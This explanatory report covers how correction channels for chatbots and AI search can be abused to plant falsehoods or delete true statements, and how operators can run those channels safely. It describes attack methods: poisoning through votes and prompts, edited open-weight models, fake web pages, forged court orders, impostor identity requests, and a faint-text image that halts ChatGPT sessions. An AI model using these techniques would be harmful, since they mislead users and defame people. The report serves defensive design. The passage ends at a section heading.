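# Correction channels for AI systems: how they are used to plant falsehoods and how to run them safely

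## How an AI system's answers get corrected, and who can ask

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the AI summaries that appear above ordinary search results, sometimes give false answers. In April 2026 the New York Times reported an analysis, cited by the American newsroom ProPublica, that found Google's AI Overviews were correct about nine times in ten. At Google's volume, that leaves tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes", though it accepts that the summaries make mistakes.

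No company can find all of its AI system's errors by itself, so companies let outsiders ask for changes. A correction channel is any route by which someone outside the operator can change an AI system's answers or stored knowledge. The operator is the company or other body that runs the system and decides what these channels may change. Unfortunately, the channels work just as well for introducing errors as for fixing them. Poisoning means placing false material where a system will learn from it or read it, so that the system later repeats the falsehood. Correction channels invite strangers to put material in those places.

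### Four places to change an answer

Suppose a chatbot gives a novelist's birth date as 4 March 1971, when the true date is 14 March 1968. An operator could try to fix the date in the model's weights, the documents the model retrieves, the assistant's memory or a filter on the output. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint with the Austrian data protection authority against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over a wrong birth date, as it announced in *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024).

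A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and they store the information the model can use without looking anything up. The error about the novelist is a tendency, spread over a great many of these numbers, to produce "1971" after certain words, so there is no single entry that someone could edit. Training a new model from scratch on corrected text might remove the error, but the energy alone can cost several million dollars, according to *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025), and nobody will spend that to correct one date.

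A cheaper method is preference tuning, which is further training based on people's ratings of the model's responses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. This method would correct the answer about the novelist only if the model sometimes gave the 1968 date and users rewarded it for doing so.

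Knowledge editing changes a single fact in a model's answers without full retraining, either through a small targeted change to its weights or through text added to its input. *Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods into three families. Some locate the weights tied to a fact and rewrite them. Others train a second network to predict the weight change that will produce the new answer. The rest leave the weights unchanged and store the new fact separately, to be retrieved when a question touches on it. Editing is also fast. Ten edits to a model with seven billion weights took almost 170 seconds with one method and under 7 seconds with another, not counting the time to train its helper network.

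Many systems also use retrieval, which means fetching documents relevant to a question and giving them to the model to use in its answer. In these systems, the operator can correct the page that gives 1971 or add one that gives 1968. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the old date can come back whenever the search finds nothing useful or finds other pages that copied the mistake.

Assistant memory consists of notes that an AI assistant saves from conversations and reads in later ones. If a user tells the assistant the right date, it may save a note of it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* also describes a text field where users can correct the summary of what the system remembers. The assistant then gives that user the corrected date, 1968, but still gives everyone else 1971.

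An output filter is a separate program that checks an answer before or while the user sees it, and stops or alters it. It is the least precise of the four. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to produce certain names, among them Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced the behaviour to hard-coded filters. Willison (2024) noted that many of the people on the list had complained of defamation, and that the block affected only the consumer apps, not the interface for programmers. The filter did not remove what the model had learned about these people. In the novelist's case, such a filter would suppress the wrong date along with every true statement about her and about anyone who shares her name.

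### The routes open to outsiders

Vote buttons, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down, are probably the most familiar correction channel. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, when a user votes on an answer, OpenAI can use the entire conversation for training, even if the user has otherwise opted out. Report forms and edit suggestions go instead to a reviewer, meaning the person, group or model that accepts or refuses a requested correction. A report form lets the user flag an error, while an edit suggestion also includes the new text. Readers can suggest edits this way on Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia.

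Legal requests rest on data protection or defamation law. In its *Europe privacy policy*, OpenAI invites people to ask it to correct or remove false output about themselves, and promises to consider each request "based on applicable law and the technical capabilities of our models". Even when the law supports a request, the company may be unable to change the model cleanly.

Users can dispute an answer in conversation without filling out a form. When a user objects, the model revises its answer, and the assistant may save the point for later. Edits to public sources also bypass the operator's staff. Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, posted an article on his own website that ranked him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, citing a championship that does not exist. ChatGPT and Google's AI products repeated the claim within 24 hours, as he reported in the BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT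 and Google's AI* (2026).

The routes differ most in their reach, which is how many people's answers an accepted correction alters, from one user to everyone.

| Route | What it can write to | Reach | Speed | How easily undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote buttons | Weights, through preference tuning | Everyone who uses the updated model | At the next model update | Hard: the operator must retrain, or restore an older model and lose the update's other changes |
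| Report forms | Whichever place the operator picks | Usually everyone | Depends on the reviewer's queue | Easy for a filter or a document, hard for weights |
| Edit suggestions | An entry or document that the system shows or retrieves | Everyone who asks about that subject | As fast as the reviewer, which may be a model | Easy if the operator keeps old versions |
| Legal requests | Any of the four places, sometimes only a filter | Everyone who uses the product concerned | Often weeks or longer | Easy for a filter, hard for weights |
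| Remarks in conversation | The current conversation and assistant memory | One user | At once | Fairly easy, but the user must delete the note and its sources |
| Edits to public sources | Documents the model retrieves | Everyone whose question brings up the page | Less than a day in the BBC test | Fairly easy to drop one page, harder to find its copies |

The rows overlap. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on, and it also trains on public web pages. A remark that at first affects only one user's answers can therefore, in principle, influence the weights of the model that serves everybody. Similarly, a false page can keep affecting a model trained on it after the page is deleted.

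Undoing a change is easy when the operator notices early. Gizmodo found that Google's summary no longer named Germain and instead said there were no prominent hot-dog eaters among technology journalists. An operator can also restore a model's earlier weights, if they are recent. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as an additional reward signal. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI restored the previous version within days, and the rollback itself took about 24 hours.

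If months of further updates had followed, the company would have had to discard those too or train the truth back in, and retraining may not fully work. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) describes models that had learned false capital cities and were then trained on the correct ones. Afterwards they preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, so they would have passed a factual check. In a card game that drew on the same knowledge, they chose correctly 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance, while clean models with the same extra training reached 88.4%. This was one narrow setup with three runs, but an operator who tests a repair only by repeating the original question could easily miss such damage.

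### Who attacks, and what they want

The weakest attacker is an ordinary user, who has no access to the training data, the weights or the document store beyond what the public interface offers. That can be enough. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) planted invented facts in a small model using only prompts and votes.

A group with many accounts can submit the same correction from each one, faking agreement among strangers that a reviewer might take as evidence. Privacy measures make this harder to defend against. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, separates votes from user and customer IDs before using them, so it probably has to spot a coordinated group before that step, because the votes are hard to trace afterwards.

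A party with an interest in the subject may need only one account and has a reason to keep trying. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain mentioned a study of questions about the best product of some kind, in which ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post ranking that company first in about 44 percent of cases. But a request from an interested party can still be correct. The novelist knows her own birth date better than anyone, even though she also has the most reason to prefer a version that makes her three years younger.

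People inside the pipeline pose the greatest danger, because a contractor who rates answers or an engineer with access to the weights does not have to persuade a reviewer. Youssef and colleagues describe a variant that uses open models, whose weights anyone can download. An attacker edits a fact in the model, uploads the altered version under a similar name and presents it as an improvement. The hosting platforms do not check that claim.

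Any of these attackers may want to plant a falsehood or remove a truth. Removals are harder for users to detect. A reader can look up the invented championship, but if an attacker persuades an operator that a true report of a fraud conviction is an error, few users will notice that the conviction is missing from an answer. But European data protection law gives people a right to have personal data erased in some circumstances even when the data are accurate, so an operator cannot treat every request to delete a true statement as an attack.

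This report does not cover two related problems. One is instructions hidden in web pages, which are meant to make a system do something, such as send out a user's files, whereas an abused correction changes what the system states as fact. The other is bulk contamination of training data, in which someone spreads large amounts of text for future models to train on, without asking for anything to be corrected.

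### False acceptance and false refusal

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake. A false acceptance occurs when the operator applies a requested change that is untrue, including the deletion of a true statement wrongly reported as an error. A false refusal occurs when the reviewer turns down a requested change that is true.

Reducing the number of false corrections accepted tends to increase the number of true ones rejected, and vice versa, because the reviewer has only the evidence to go on, and honest and dishonest requests often come with the same evidence. For example, a reviewer can't tell a novelist whose real birth date appears in no public source from one who is lying about hers. A reviewer who demands a published source will reject both.

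In a hypothetical example, a reviewer receives 1,000 correction requests, of which 900 are true, and accepts 5% of the false ones and refuses 10% of the true ones. Five falsehoods get in, and 90 people with valid complaints are refused. If an attacker then sends another 9,000 false requests, 455 falsehoods get in, even though the reviewer's error rates haven't changed. A low error rate on honest requests is therefore little assurance of safety, because the attacker decides how many attempts to make.

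The trade-off is clear when the reviewer is a model judging a remark in conversation. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models factual questions with a suggested answer, correct in half the cases, that came from either the user or a credible source. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 21%. When the suggestion came from the credible source, the figures were 98% and 27%, so Opus 5 rejected most suggestions from the credible source as well as most from users. Instructions to resist the user, which mentioned no one else, also made models less likely to accept suggestions from credible sources.

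Training produces the same effect. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to keep a correct answer when a user pushes back without evidence. On one fact-checking dataset, a Llama model with eight billion weights gave in 32.9 percentage points less often, but its rate of correcting a wrong answer after seeing real evidence fell by about 50 points. Training only on good evidence often had the opposite result. When they trained the Llama model both to resist unsupported pushback and to accept good evidence, however, both skills improved on three of four datasets. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) had already reported that balanced training worked better than training on either skill alone. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the measured trade-off also depends on how much a model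 may write before it answers. With room to reason, a model can correct itself even when the user's challenge includes no evidence.

An operator could avoid false acceptances entirely by refusing every request, but this would harm people about whom models state falsehoods. ChatGPT called a man named Holmen a murderer and mixed in true details such as his home town, as the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* recounts. James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, alleges that Google's summaries said he was serving a life sentence and went on making false claims long after he told the company they were wrong. His amended complaint dates from October 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) notes that he has not yet proved any of his allegations.

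Companies that refuse to correct false AI answers may also be held liable in court. A Munich court held Google liable for summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*; So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). Google is contesting the ruling. By late October, two German courts had treated AI answers as the platform's own speech (Forrester, 2026, *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*). In the United States, Google failed in July to end a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck (Claims Journal, 2026, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*).

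European data protection law takes a similar position. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a birth date invented by an AI system counts as personal data, and that the duty of accuracy covers it however hard it is to fix technically. It also acknowledges a weakness in the law: "The remedies assume a record that can be corrected."

Closing the correction channel would not keep attackers out, because AI systems also draw on the web, which operators do not control. While checking a Texas businessman's companies, ProPublica's reporters found a website for an oil storage firm that supposedly had more than 850 employees and six global hubs. The company existed on paper, but everything on the site appeared to be fictional, and it was apparently made with a website builder that costs $2.99 a month. Google's AI Overview presented the firm as real and credited it with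 an industry award. The web host suspended the site after the reporters contacted it.

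## Taking in a request and checking who is asking

A usable request gives the exact statement, the proposed change, the evidence, the requester's identity where that matters, and any interest the requester has in the outcome. A reviewer can't do much with "your chatbot has my age wrong." The novelist from the earlier example might write, "On 2 December your assistant was asked when I was born and answered 4 March 1971. The date should be 14 March 1968. I attach an extract from the birth register, and I am the person concerned."

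A request should include the exact statement and the question that produced it, because a model can answer two wordings of the same question differently. CNIL, the French data protection authority, accepts in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that a developer may ask for the prompts that the requester believes reveal the data. It also warns that people can blame the model for something that came from a web search or a connected document store. If the request includes whether the assistant cited a page, the reviewer is less likely to make the fix in the wrong place.

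The evidence has to support the new statement as well as undermine the old one. *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data* (Häuselmann and Custers, 2024) states that European law requires people to bring objectively verifiable evidence that the replacement data are accurate. This works for a birth date but works badly when a model has invented a crime, because few people can document that they never did something. In that case the operator should look for a source behind the accusation and withdraw it if there is none.

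A form should also ask whether the requester, or their employer or client, stands to gain from the change. Honest people will disclose their interest, and when a liar answers no, the false answer gives the operator a clear reason to reverse the change and review the account's other requests.

### When identity helps

When only one person has the right to make a request, the operator needs to check identity, for example to make sure that a request in a novelist's name doesn't come from a rival. But proving who she is says very little about whether her claim is true. If she denies having plagiarised another writer, her passport doesn't show whether she did, and a convicted fraudster can prove his identity as easily as anyone else. If a stranger sends a link to a court judgment, the reviewer can check it without knowing his name. Requiring identification for such requests would only discourage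 people who have reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee reporting a false statement about her own company.

Birth dates are an exception, since the same document shows who the requester is and what the date should be. Someone who alters one scan of an identity card can use it both to pass the identity check and to support the false date. To change a birth date, the reviewer needs a second source that did not come from the requester.

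### The right to rectification

In Europe, the legal basis for correction requests is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its accuracy principle, Article 5(1)(d), requires a controller to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, usually the operator in the case of a chatbot. Article 16 gives each person the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary with a supplementary statement.

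The same part of the regulation, which Luxembourg's regulator reproduces as CNPD's *CHAPTER III*, sets out the procedure. The controller has one month to tell the requester what it has done. It can take two more months if the requests are complex or numerous, and it must give reasons for a refusal. Under Article 12(6), a controller with "reasonable doubts" about who is asking may request the additional information it needs to confirm the person's identity. The controller must already have those doubts, so the article doesn't support demanding a passport from everybody. The CNIL takes the same view of requests about training data, and adds that the operator may not use the extra information for anything else.

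Article 12(5) allows the controller to charge a reasonable fee or refuse to act if a person's requests are manifestly unfounded or excessive, in particular because they are repetitive. The controller must show that the requests meet this standard.

Article 18 is easier to abuse. A person who contests the accuracy of their personal data can require the controller to restrict its use while the controller checks it. This protects someone whom a chatbot falsely calls a murderer, but it could also help someone who disputes a true report, since the report might disappear during the check. The article makes exceptions for the rights of others and for important public interests, and an operator can shorten the restriction by checking quickly.

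### The complaints against OpenAI

noyb's complaint about a wrong birth date, filed in April 2024, tested these rights on a very small error. noyb did not name the complainant, but its founder, the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that it was him. OpenAI answered that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts, as heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* recounts. noyb's objection was that a block would also hide everything else about him.

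Techdirt's *Can ChatGPT Violate Your Privacy Rights If It Doesn't Store Your Data?* objects that if an acquaintance guessed someone's birthday wrongly, nobody would claim a legal right to make him memorise the correct one. The comparison fits the model's weights, which contain no entry for the date, but it fits the product less well because OpenAI can decide whether its assistant guesses birthdays at all.

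The case has moved slowly. The Austrian authority tried conciliation, then concluded in September 2024 that it did not have sole jurisdiction. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises OpenAI because the company's main European establishment is in Ireland, passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The complaint was still pending in December 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

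The second complaint concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role or criminal record. ChatGPT had invented a story in which he killed two of his sons, tried to kill the third and served 21 years. Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a template reply, according to the complaint that noyb (2025) filed with the Norwegian authority in March 2025. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model (train it further) to give accurate results about him. It also asked for a temporary limit on processing his data and suggested a fine.

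ChatGPT has since stopped repeating the story. According to heise online, noyb attributes this to web search, so the change may come from the pages the model retrieves rather than from a change to the model itself. An operator should therefore test a repair with search both on and off. The Irish regulator took over as lead authority in June 2025, and the noyb case page still listed the complaint as pending in late November 2026, twenty months after filing.

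Neither case has yet produced a decision on whether blocking is enough. It is also disputed whether an invented statement counts as personal data at all. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Jansen, October 2026) argues that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. An invented murder conviction attached to a real name and a real town looks factual.

### What regulators accept as a correction

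The CNIL's guidance of January 2026 is the most practical so far. The CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy and lets a developer handle several requests in one periodic retraining. If that can't happen within the legal deadline, the developer may filter the system's output in the meantime. If retraining would be disproportionate, the developer may rely on filters alone, provided it shows that they work and that users can't get around them. Whether retraining is disproportionate depends on the cost to the developer and the harm to the person. The CNIL's examples of harmful errors include falsely stating that someone committed a crime or has died.

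OpenAI's answer to Schrems could be lawful under the CNIL's reasoning for a wrong birthday, if the block was effective, but the same answer would need a much better justification in Holmen's case. This is an inference, since the CNIL is not deciding either case.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, addressed accuracy in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), open for comment until 30 October. Where a model will foreseeably produce personal data, the draft applies the accuracy principle to the model's output as well as its training data. But the EDPB (2026) concedes that, with present techniques, "personal data cannot be easily deleted from a model". For especially sensitive data, such as health or political opinions, it recommends filters immediately and, as a longer-term possibility, "unlearning",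 which means removing the influence of particular training data.

Ireland will probably matter most because both complaints are there, but it has published little on this. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) has a section on the right to object to processing but none on rectification.

An earlier Irish case shows how little an operator can do with a verified name. A person in the Netherlands had asked OpenAI for all the data about them used in training. OpenAI replied that its training data are unstructured and have no index of people. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but would miss other mentions of the person. It ran such a search and found nothing. It promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training. The regulator treated the dispute as resolved, according to the Data Protection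 Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025).

Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research and guidance in *Models in the dark* and concluded that operators do not yet have the technical means to meet many GDPR requirements. They worry that operators could use "we cannot identify you in the model" as a loophole for refusing requests. They also point out that if an operator has published its weights, other companies may have built their own models on them, and correcting the original does not correct those models. The GDPR requires a controller that made data public to take reasonable steps to tell others about an erasure, but it imposes no comparable duty for a rectification.

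### Requests that remove something true

Someone who wants a true statement removed can use the same forms as Holmen, and search engines have dealt with such requests for years. In the United States, copyright owners can send a search company a notice that a page infringes their rights. The company keeps its legal protection by removing the listing promptly, so it has a reason to remove it before checking the claim.

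In November 2023 Google sued two men it believed were in Vietnam. It alleged that they and their associates had opened at least 65 Google accounts and sent thousands of fraudulent copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses to push competitors' pages out of search results. A shop that removes a rival from the results can take the rival's customers.

Many bad notices involve no fraud. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) studied a random sample from 108 million removal requests, most of them to Google's web search. About one in 25 targeted material that plainly did not match the copyrighted work, and more than a quarter had features that cast doubt on their validity. Automated systems sent most of the requests, so these figures reflect carelessness as much as dishonesty.

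People also forge court orders, which look like stronger evidence. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in *Shenanigans (Internet Takedown Edition)* (2021), documented dozens of forged orders that people submitted to get pages removed from search results. Others obtained genuine orders by suing an invented defendant, who promptly "admitted" to the libel. A reviewer can catch forgeries by looking up the case number with the court instead of trusting the file attached to the request. A genuine order from a sham lawsuit would pass that check, so the reviewer also has to ask whether the person who actually wrote the statement took part in the case.

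The methods would carry over to AI systems with little change. A forged judgment is as useful against a chatbot's answer as against a search listing, and a company would benefit just as much if an assistant stopped recommending its rival. The safeguards carry over less well, because a copyright notice names a web address whose owner can notice the loss and object, while nobody owns a chatbot's sentence about a fraud conviction. The nearest substitute is the publisher of the report behind that sentence, whom an operator could notify before acting on a removal request.

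Volokh could find the forgeries partly because Google sends copies of many removal requests to Lumen, a public research archive. Outsiders can't find forgeries this way if an operator keeps its correction requests entirely secret. The operator could publish the requests with personal details removed, though if a request is about a private person, even the disputed statement may reveal too much.

### How impostors pass identity checks

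An attacker can also make a request in someone else's name. The best evidence comes from a test of another GDPR right, the right to obtain a copy of one's data. *GDPArrrrr* (Pavur and Knerr, 2019) describes how James Pavur sent such requests to more than 150 companies in the name of his fiancée and co-author, Casey Knerr, with her consent. According to Inside Privacy, 24 percent of the companies ultimately handed over personal information.

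Some companies started with a sensible identity check but dropped it when Pavur objected. One asked for a passport number and, when he declined, accepted a postmarked envelope instead, Dark Reading reported. A handful of companies mistakenly deleted her account when he had only asked for data. This may be the most relevant result for a correction channel, where an impostor wants to change or delete information rather than get a copy of it.

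Di Martino, Meers and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Identification Issues in GDPR ‘Right Of Access’ Policies*, point out that the study was not peer reviewed and that Pavur and Knerr judged some checks weak in theory without trying to defeat them. Pavur and Knerr also used information gained from the first half of the companies when testing the second half. But other tests found similar weaknesses. Bufalieri and colleagues, in *GDPR* (2020), tried 326 organisations and found that 8.9% of controllers disclosed data regardless of who was really asking. In an earlier test with forged or publicly available information, Di Martino's group obtained full access to a person's data at 15 of 55 organisations.

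Warning companies about the problem didn't reliably fix it. Di Martino and colleagues went back to 40 organisations two years after warning them. Of those that had been vulnerable, 53% had not corrected their policy, and 27% of those that had been safe had possibly become weaker. The researchers also explain that a photocopied identity card proves little because companies often let people black out everything except the name, birth date and portrait, which an attacker can find on social media and paste onto another card. Access to an email address the company already has on file is a better test, although it fails if the attacker controls the inbox.

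Verifying a requester is harder for an AI operator, which often has no records to check the person against. A retailer could ask Knerr what she last bought, but OpenAI has no such history for someone who appears in its model only because a newspaper wrote about them. *VICEROY* (2021) proposes a way for people without accounts to verify their requests, but the proof concerns data that a business collected from its own visitors, and the subject of a news report may never have visited the operator's site.

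If the operator has an account for the person, a login is a reasonable check for private data such as assistant memory. For public statements, the operator could write to a contact address it found independently, for example on the novelist's publisher's website, and ask whether she sent the request. This takes a few days and doesn't work for people like Holmen, who have no public contact page. For them, examining the disputed statement carefully is more useful than asking for another scan of an ID card.

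### Blocking a name

When an operator can't correct a statement, it may block the person's name altogether, as OpenAI did in ChatGPT in late 2024. This stops the libel quickly, but it also harms people who did nothing wrong.

Jonathan Turley, a law professor, was one of the people blocked, and the assistant could no longer discuss his books or public work. A teacher with a pupil of the same name couldn't get help with a class list. Ars Technica also described how anyone could exploit the block by putting a blocked name in faint type in an image, which could cut off the session when ChatGPT read it.

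Name blocks also reward bad-faith requests, even when the complaint is accurate. Suppose a chatbot correctly reports a businessman's fraud conviction but gets his birth date wrong. If he complains about the date and the operator's standard response is to block his name, the chatbot also stops reporting the conviction. An impostor could get a competitor's name blocked by posing as the competitor and reporting a real but trivial error. The reviewer would confirm the error and might therefore accept the request.

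For these reasons the operator should judge a block as if it deleted everything it would hide. By that standard, the businessman's wrong birthday clearly does not justify removing the conviction. The GDPR also limits erasure where processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information. A narrower filter does less damage, such as one that blocks only the birth date or one that stops the assistant from combining Holmen's name with a murder charge, although a rephrased question may get past it.

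The CNIL prefers general rules against producing personal data to a blacklist of people who have exercised their rights, and recommends such rules where producing personal data is not the purpose of the output. Outsiders may be able to work out who is on a blacklist by comparing the system's outputs, so that a request for privacy draws attention to the person who made it. But an assistant that follows a general rule and hides every personal detail can't answer an ordinary question about a politician. Graßhoff and colleagues doubt that filters can be much more than an emergency measure, because the data stay in the model and people have repeatedly found ways around filters. An operator that uses a name block anyway should give it an expiry date, such as the next retraining, and tell users when it is withholding an answer.

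### Limits on accounts and request rates

The reviewer in the earlier hypothetical accepted 5% of false requests. If someone submits the same falsehood from ten accounts, and the reviewer has an independent 5% chance of accepting each request, the probability that at least one gets through is 40%. With 65 accounts, the number in Google's lawsuit, it is 96%.

A rate limit caps the number of requests from one account in a given period. In Google's case, the alleged fraud involved about 1,800 web addresses per account. A lifetime cap of ten addresses would have forced the defendants to open some 11,700 accounts instead of 65. The fraud would still have been possible, but more expensive and easier to spot. The cap would also hinder people who find many real errors, such as a librarian checking entries on local history or a lawyer acting for several clients. An operator can raise the cap for accounts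 whose earlier corrections held up, although a patient attacker can earn that trust by submitting true corrections first.

Limits on repeated claims are probably more useful than limits on people. After refusing a change, the operator can decline to review the same change again, from any account, unless someone brings new evidence. This removes most of the advantage of having 65 accounts. Without the exception for new evidence, an attacker could submit a true correction badly, get it refused, and so block an honest person who later brings the documents.

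A minimum account age blocks accounts newly opened to plant a falsehood, until attackers learn to open them in advance or buy old ones. It also delays people who have just discovered a false statement about themselves, many of whom have never used the product. A 30-day wait would use up nearly all of the month the GDPR allows for a response. An operator can instead accept every request immediately and use account age only to decide how much checking a change needs before it reaches all users. The operator can't require an account to exercise the legal right to correction, so people can always get around these limits by sending a letter. The staff who open the letters therefore need the same record of earlier refusals.

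Linking accounts means looking for signs that one person controls several of them, such as a shared device, payment card or network address. These signs are unreliable because a family may share a computer, a school may share a network address, and an organisation like noyb may send complaints for many unrelated people. If the operator refuses all linked requests, it will refuse these people too. It does less harm to group the requests and review the claim once, without counting the accounts as independent support. Linking also requires the operator to collect and keep more data about people who write in, including people who are complaining about how much data it already holds.

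## Checking whether the requested change is true

Once an operator has a usable request, it must check whether the proposed change is true. Researching every request by hand takes a lot of time, so an operator may have a model do it, as xAI does on its encyclopedia, Grokipedia.

### How a model reviews a request

The model first works out exactly what the requester is claiming. The novelist makes two claims, that the 1971 date is wrong and that 1968 is right. The model then opens the sources she supplied and checks that they exist, concern the right person and support the new date. Next it searches for other sources to compare with hers. Finally it accepts or refuses the change, usually with written reasons.

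Each of these steps can go wrong. The model might read a page about another writer with the same name, or rely on a page that the requester put online last week. Its search might return ten pages that all copied the 1971 mistake, and the model would then refuse a true correction. The search matters most when the requester is dishonest, because a liar will supply only sources that support the lie.

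### Grokipedia's reviewer

Grokipedia opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles written or adapted by Grok, xAI's chatbot. Readers can highlight a passage and suggest a correction through a form. Grok then decides on each suggestion and explains its decision (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026, *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*). On Wikipedia, by contrast, volunteers edit articles directly and undo each other's edits. Each Grokipedia article has a public log of suggestions and their outcomes, so outsiders can study Grok's decisions.

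In the early months, Grok decided on the median suggested edit to Grokipedia in about three minutes, according to Tow Center figures cited in DiResta and Robertson's *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (2026). The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, also found that Grok accepted 70% of people's suggestions and about two-thirds of its own. By the time CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reported these results in February, Grok was making more than three-quarters of all suggestions itself.

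DiResta and Robertson later collected 225,496 suggested edits from 34,519 pages. Before late April 2026, Grok had approved 76.5% of the factual ones. This doesn't show that Grok became more lenient after the Tow Center's study, because the two figures cover different periods and different kinds of request.

Thirteen contributors made 42.6% of all human suggestions, nearly 40,000 edits, and the busiest submitted over 8,000 corrections on 4,000 pages. More than half of contributors made only one suggestion. Grok's acceptance rate for people therefore depends heavily on the quality of those thirteen people's suggestions, and it could be quite different for a newcomer with a single complaint.

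The requests also clustered on contentious subjects. Hadad and colleagues compared 845 pages that received at least two edits on both Wikipedia and Grokipedia in the first weeks of Grokipedia's editing feature. Wikipedia's editors concentrated on pages about people in the news, while Grokipedia's contributors favored Elon Musk and his companies, Adolf Hitler, Vladimir Putin, COVID-19 and climate change. The site's novelty may partly explain this, but the reviewer still received many of its requests on topics where people have strong motives to mislead it.

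### The halt in April 2026

On 24 April Grok approved twelve edits to the article on ChatGPT. As far as DiResta and Robertson could tell, it then stopped reviewing suggestions anywhere on the site. They submitted an easy one, that SpaceX had gone public in June. Other people had already suggested the same update, and all the requests stayed "in review". They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the articles' text.

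By early August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. People had submitted an average of 216 a week since the halt, or about 3,000 in total, so many of the suggestions had probably been waiting since before then. A median response time of three minutes does not rule out thousands of requests that never get an answer. xAI left the form open without announcing the halt, so someone trying to correct a false statement about themselves could not know that no decision would come.

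The log had become unreliable too. Grokipedia ties each suggestion to the passage the user highlighted, and on 14 March a mass rewrite of the articles apparently broke many of these links. Edits that Grok had accepted then appeared in the log as rejected, with the error message "Highlighted section not found". On the page about the actress Prunella Scales, the site had recorded ten edits from its first weeks as approved. Nine of them later appeared as rejected, although the article seemed to include the changes. If the researchers counted relabelled edits as rejected, the real approval rate was higher than their figure of 76.5%.

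Grok was processing readers' suggestions again by 30 September, according to the Turkish technology site CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). The journalism professor Bill Adair also dates the restart to late September in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026). Version 0.3 followed around 1 October. It was mainly a redesign, and editing had already resumed by then, according to the Chinese site IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026).

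### What the acceptance rates leave out

Neither the Tow Center nor DiResta and Robertson measured how many of the accepted edits were false, so their figures cannot show whether Grok is a good reviewer. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 requests are true. A perfect reviewer accepts only those 700, which is an acceptance rate of 70%. A reviewer that ignores the evidence and accepts 70% of requests at random has the same rate, but it accepts about 210 false requests and refuses about 210 true ones.

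DiResta and Robertson point out that 97% of the submissions were tagged as factual updates, and conclude that spam had not overwhelmed the system. They are probably right about crude vandalism, but the tag gives the type of change, not whether it is true. Someone planting a false birth date could also file it as a factual update.

There are reasons to doubt Grok's checking in general. Adair found 32 errors in the article about himself, which was labeled as fact-checked by Grok. A second article credited him with the 19-year minor league baseball career of another Bill Adair, who died in 2002. CJR reported that on 31 January 2026 Grok suggested adding to Musk's article that he had never been mentioned in the Epstein files. A new batch of the files, which the US government had released the day before, mentioned him several times.

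Grok made these errors mainly when writing articles and proposing changes, and it may do better when it judges other people's requests. But the same model does both jobs, so if it confuses two people when it writes an article, it may confuse them again when one of them asks for a correction.

The missing figure, the share of accepted edits that are false, would not be hard to estimate. An operator, or an outsider with access to a reliable log, could draw 400 accepted edits at random and have people research each one. If 20 were false, the estimate would be 5%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. A similar sample of refused edits would give the share of refusals that were mistaken.

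Random samples would probably contain few deliberate attacks, so the operator should also send invented claims to the reviewer and count how many it accepts. The operator should run this test on a private copy of the site, because a test on the live site would publish any falsehoods the reviewer accepted.

### Removing something that never happened

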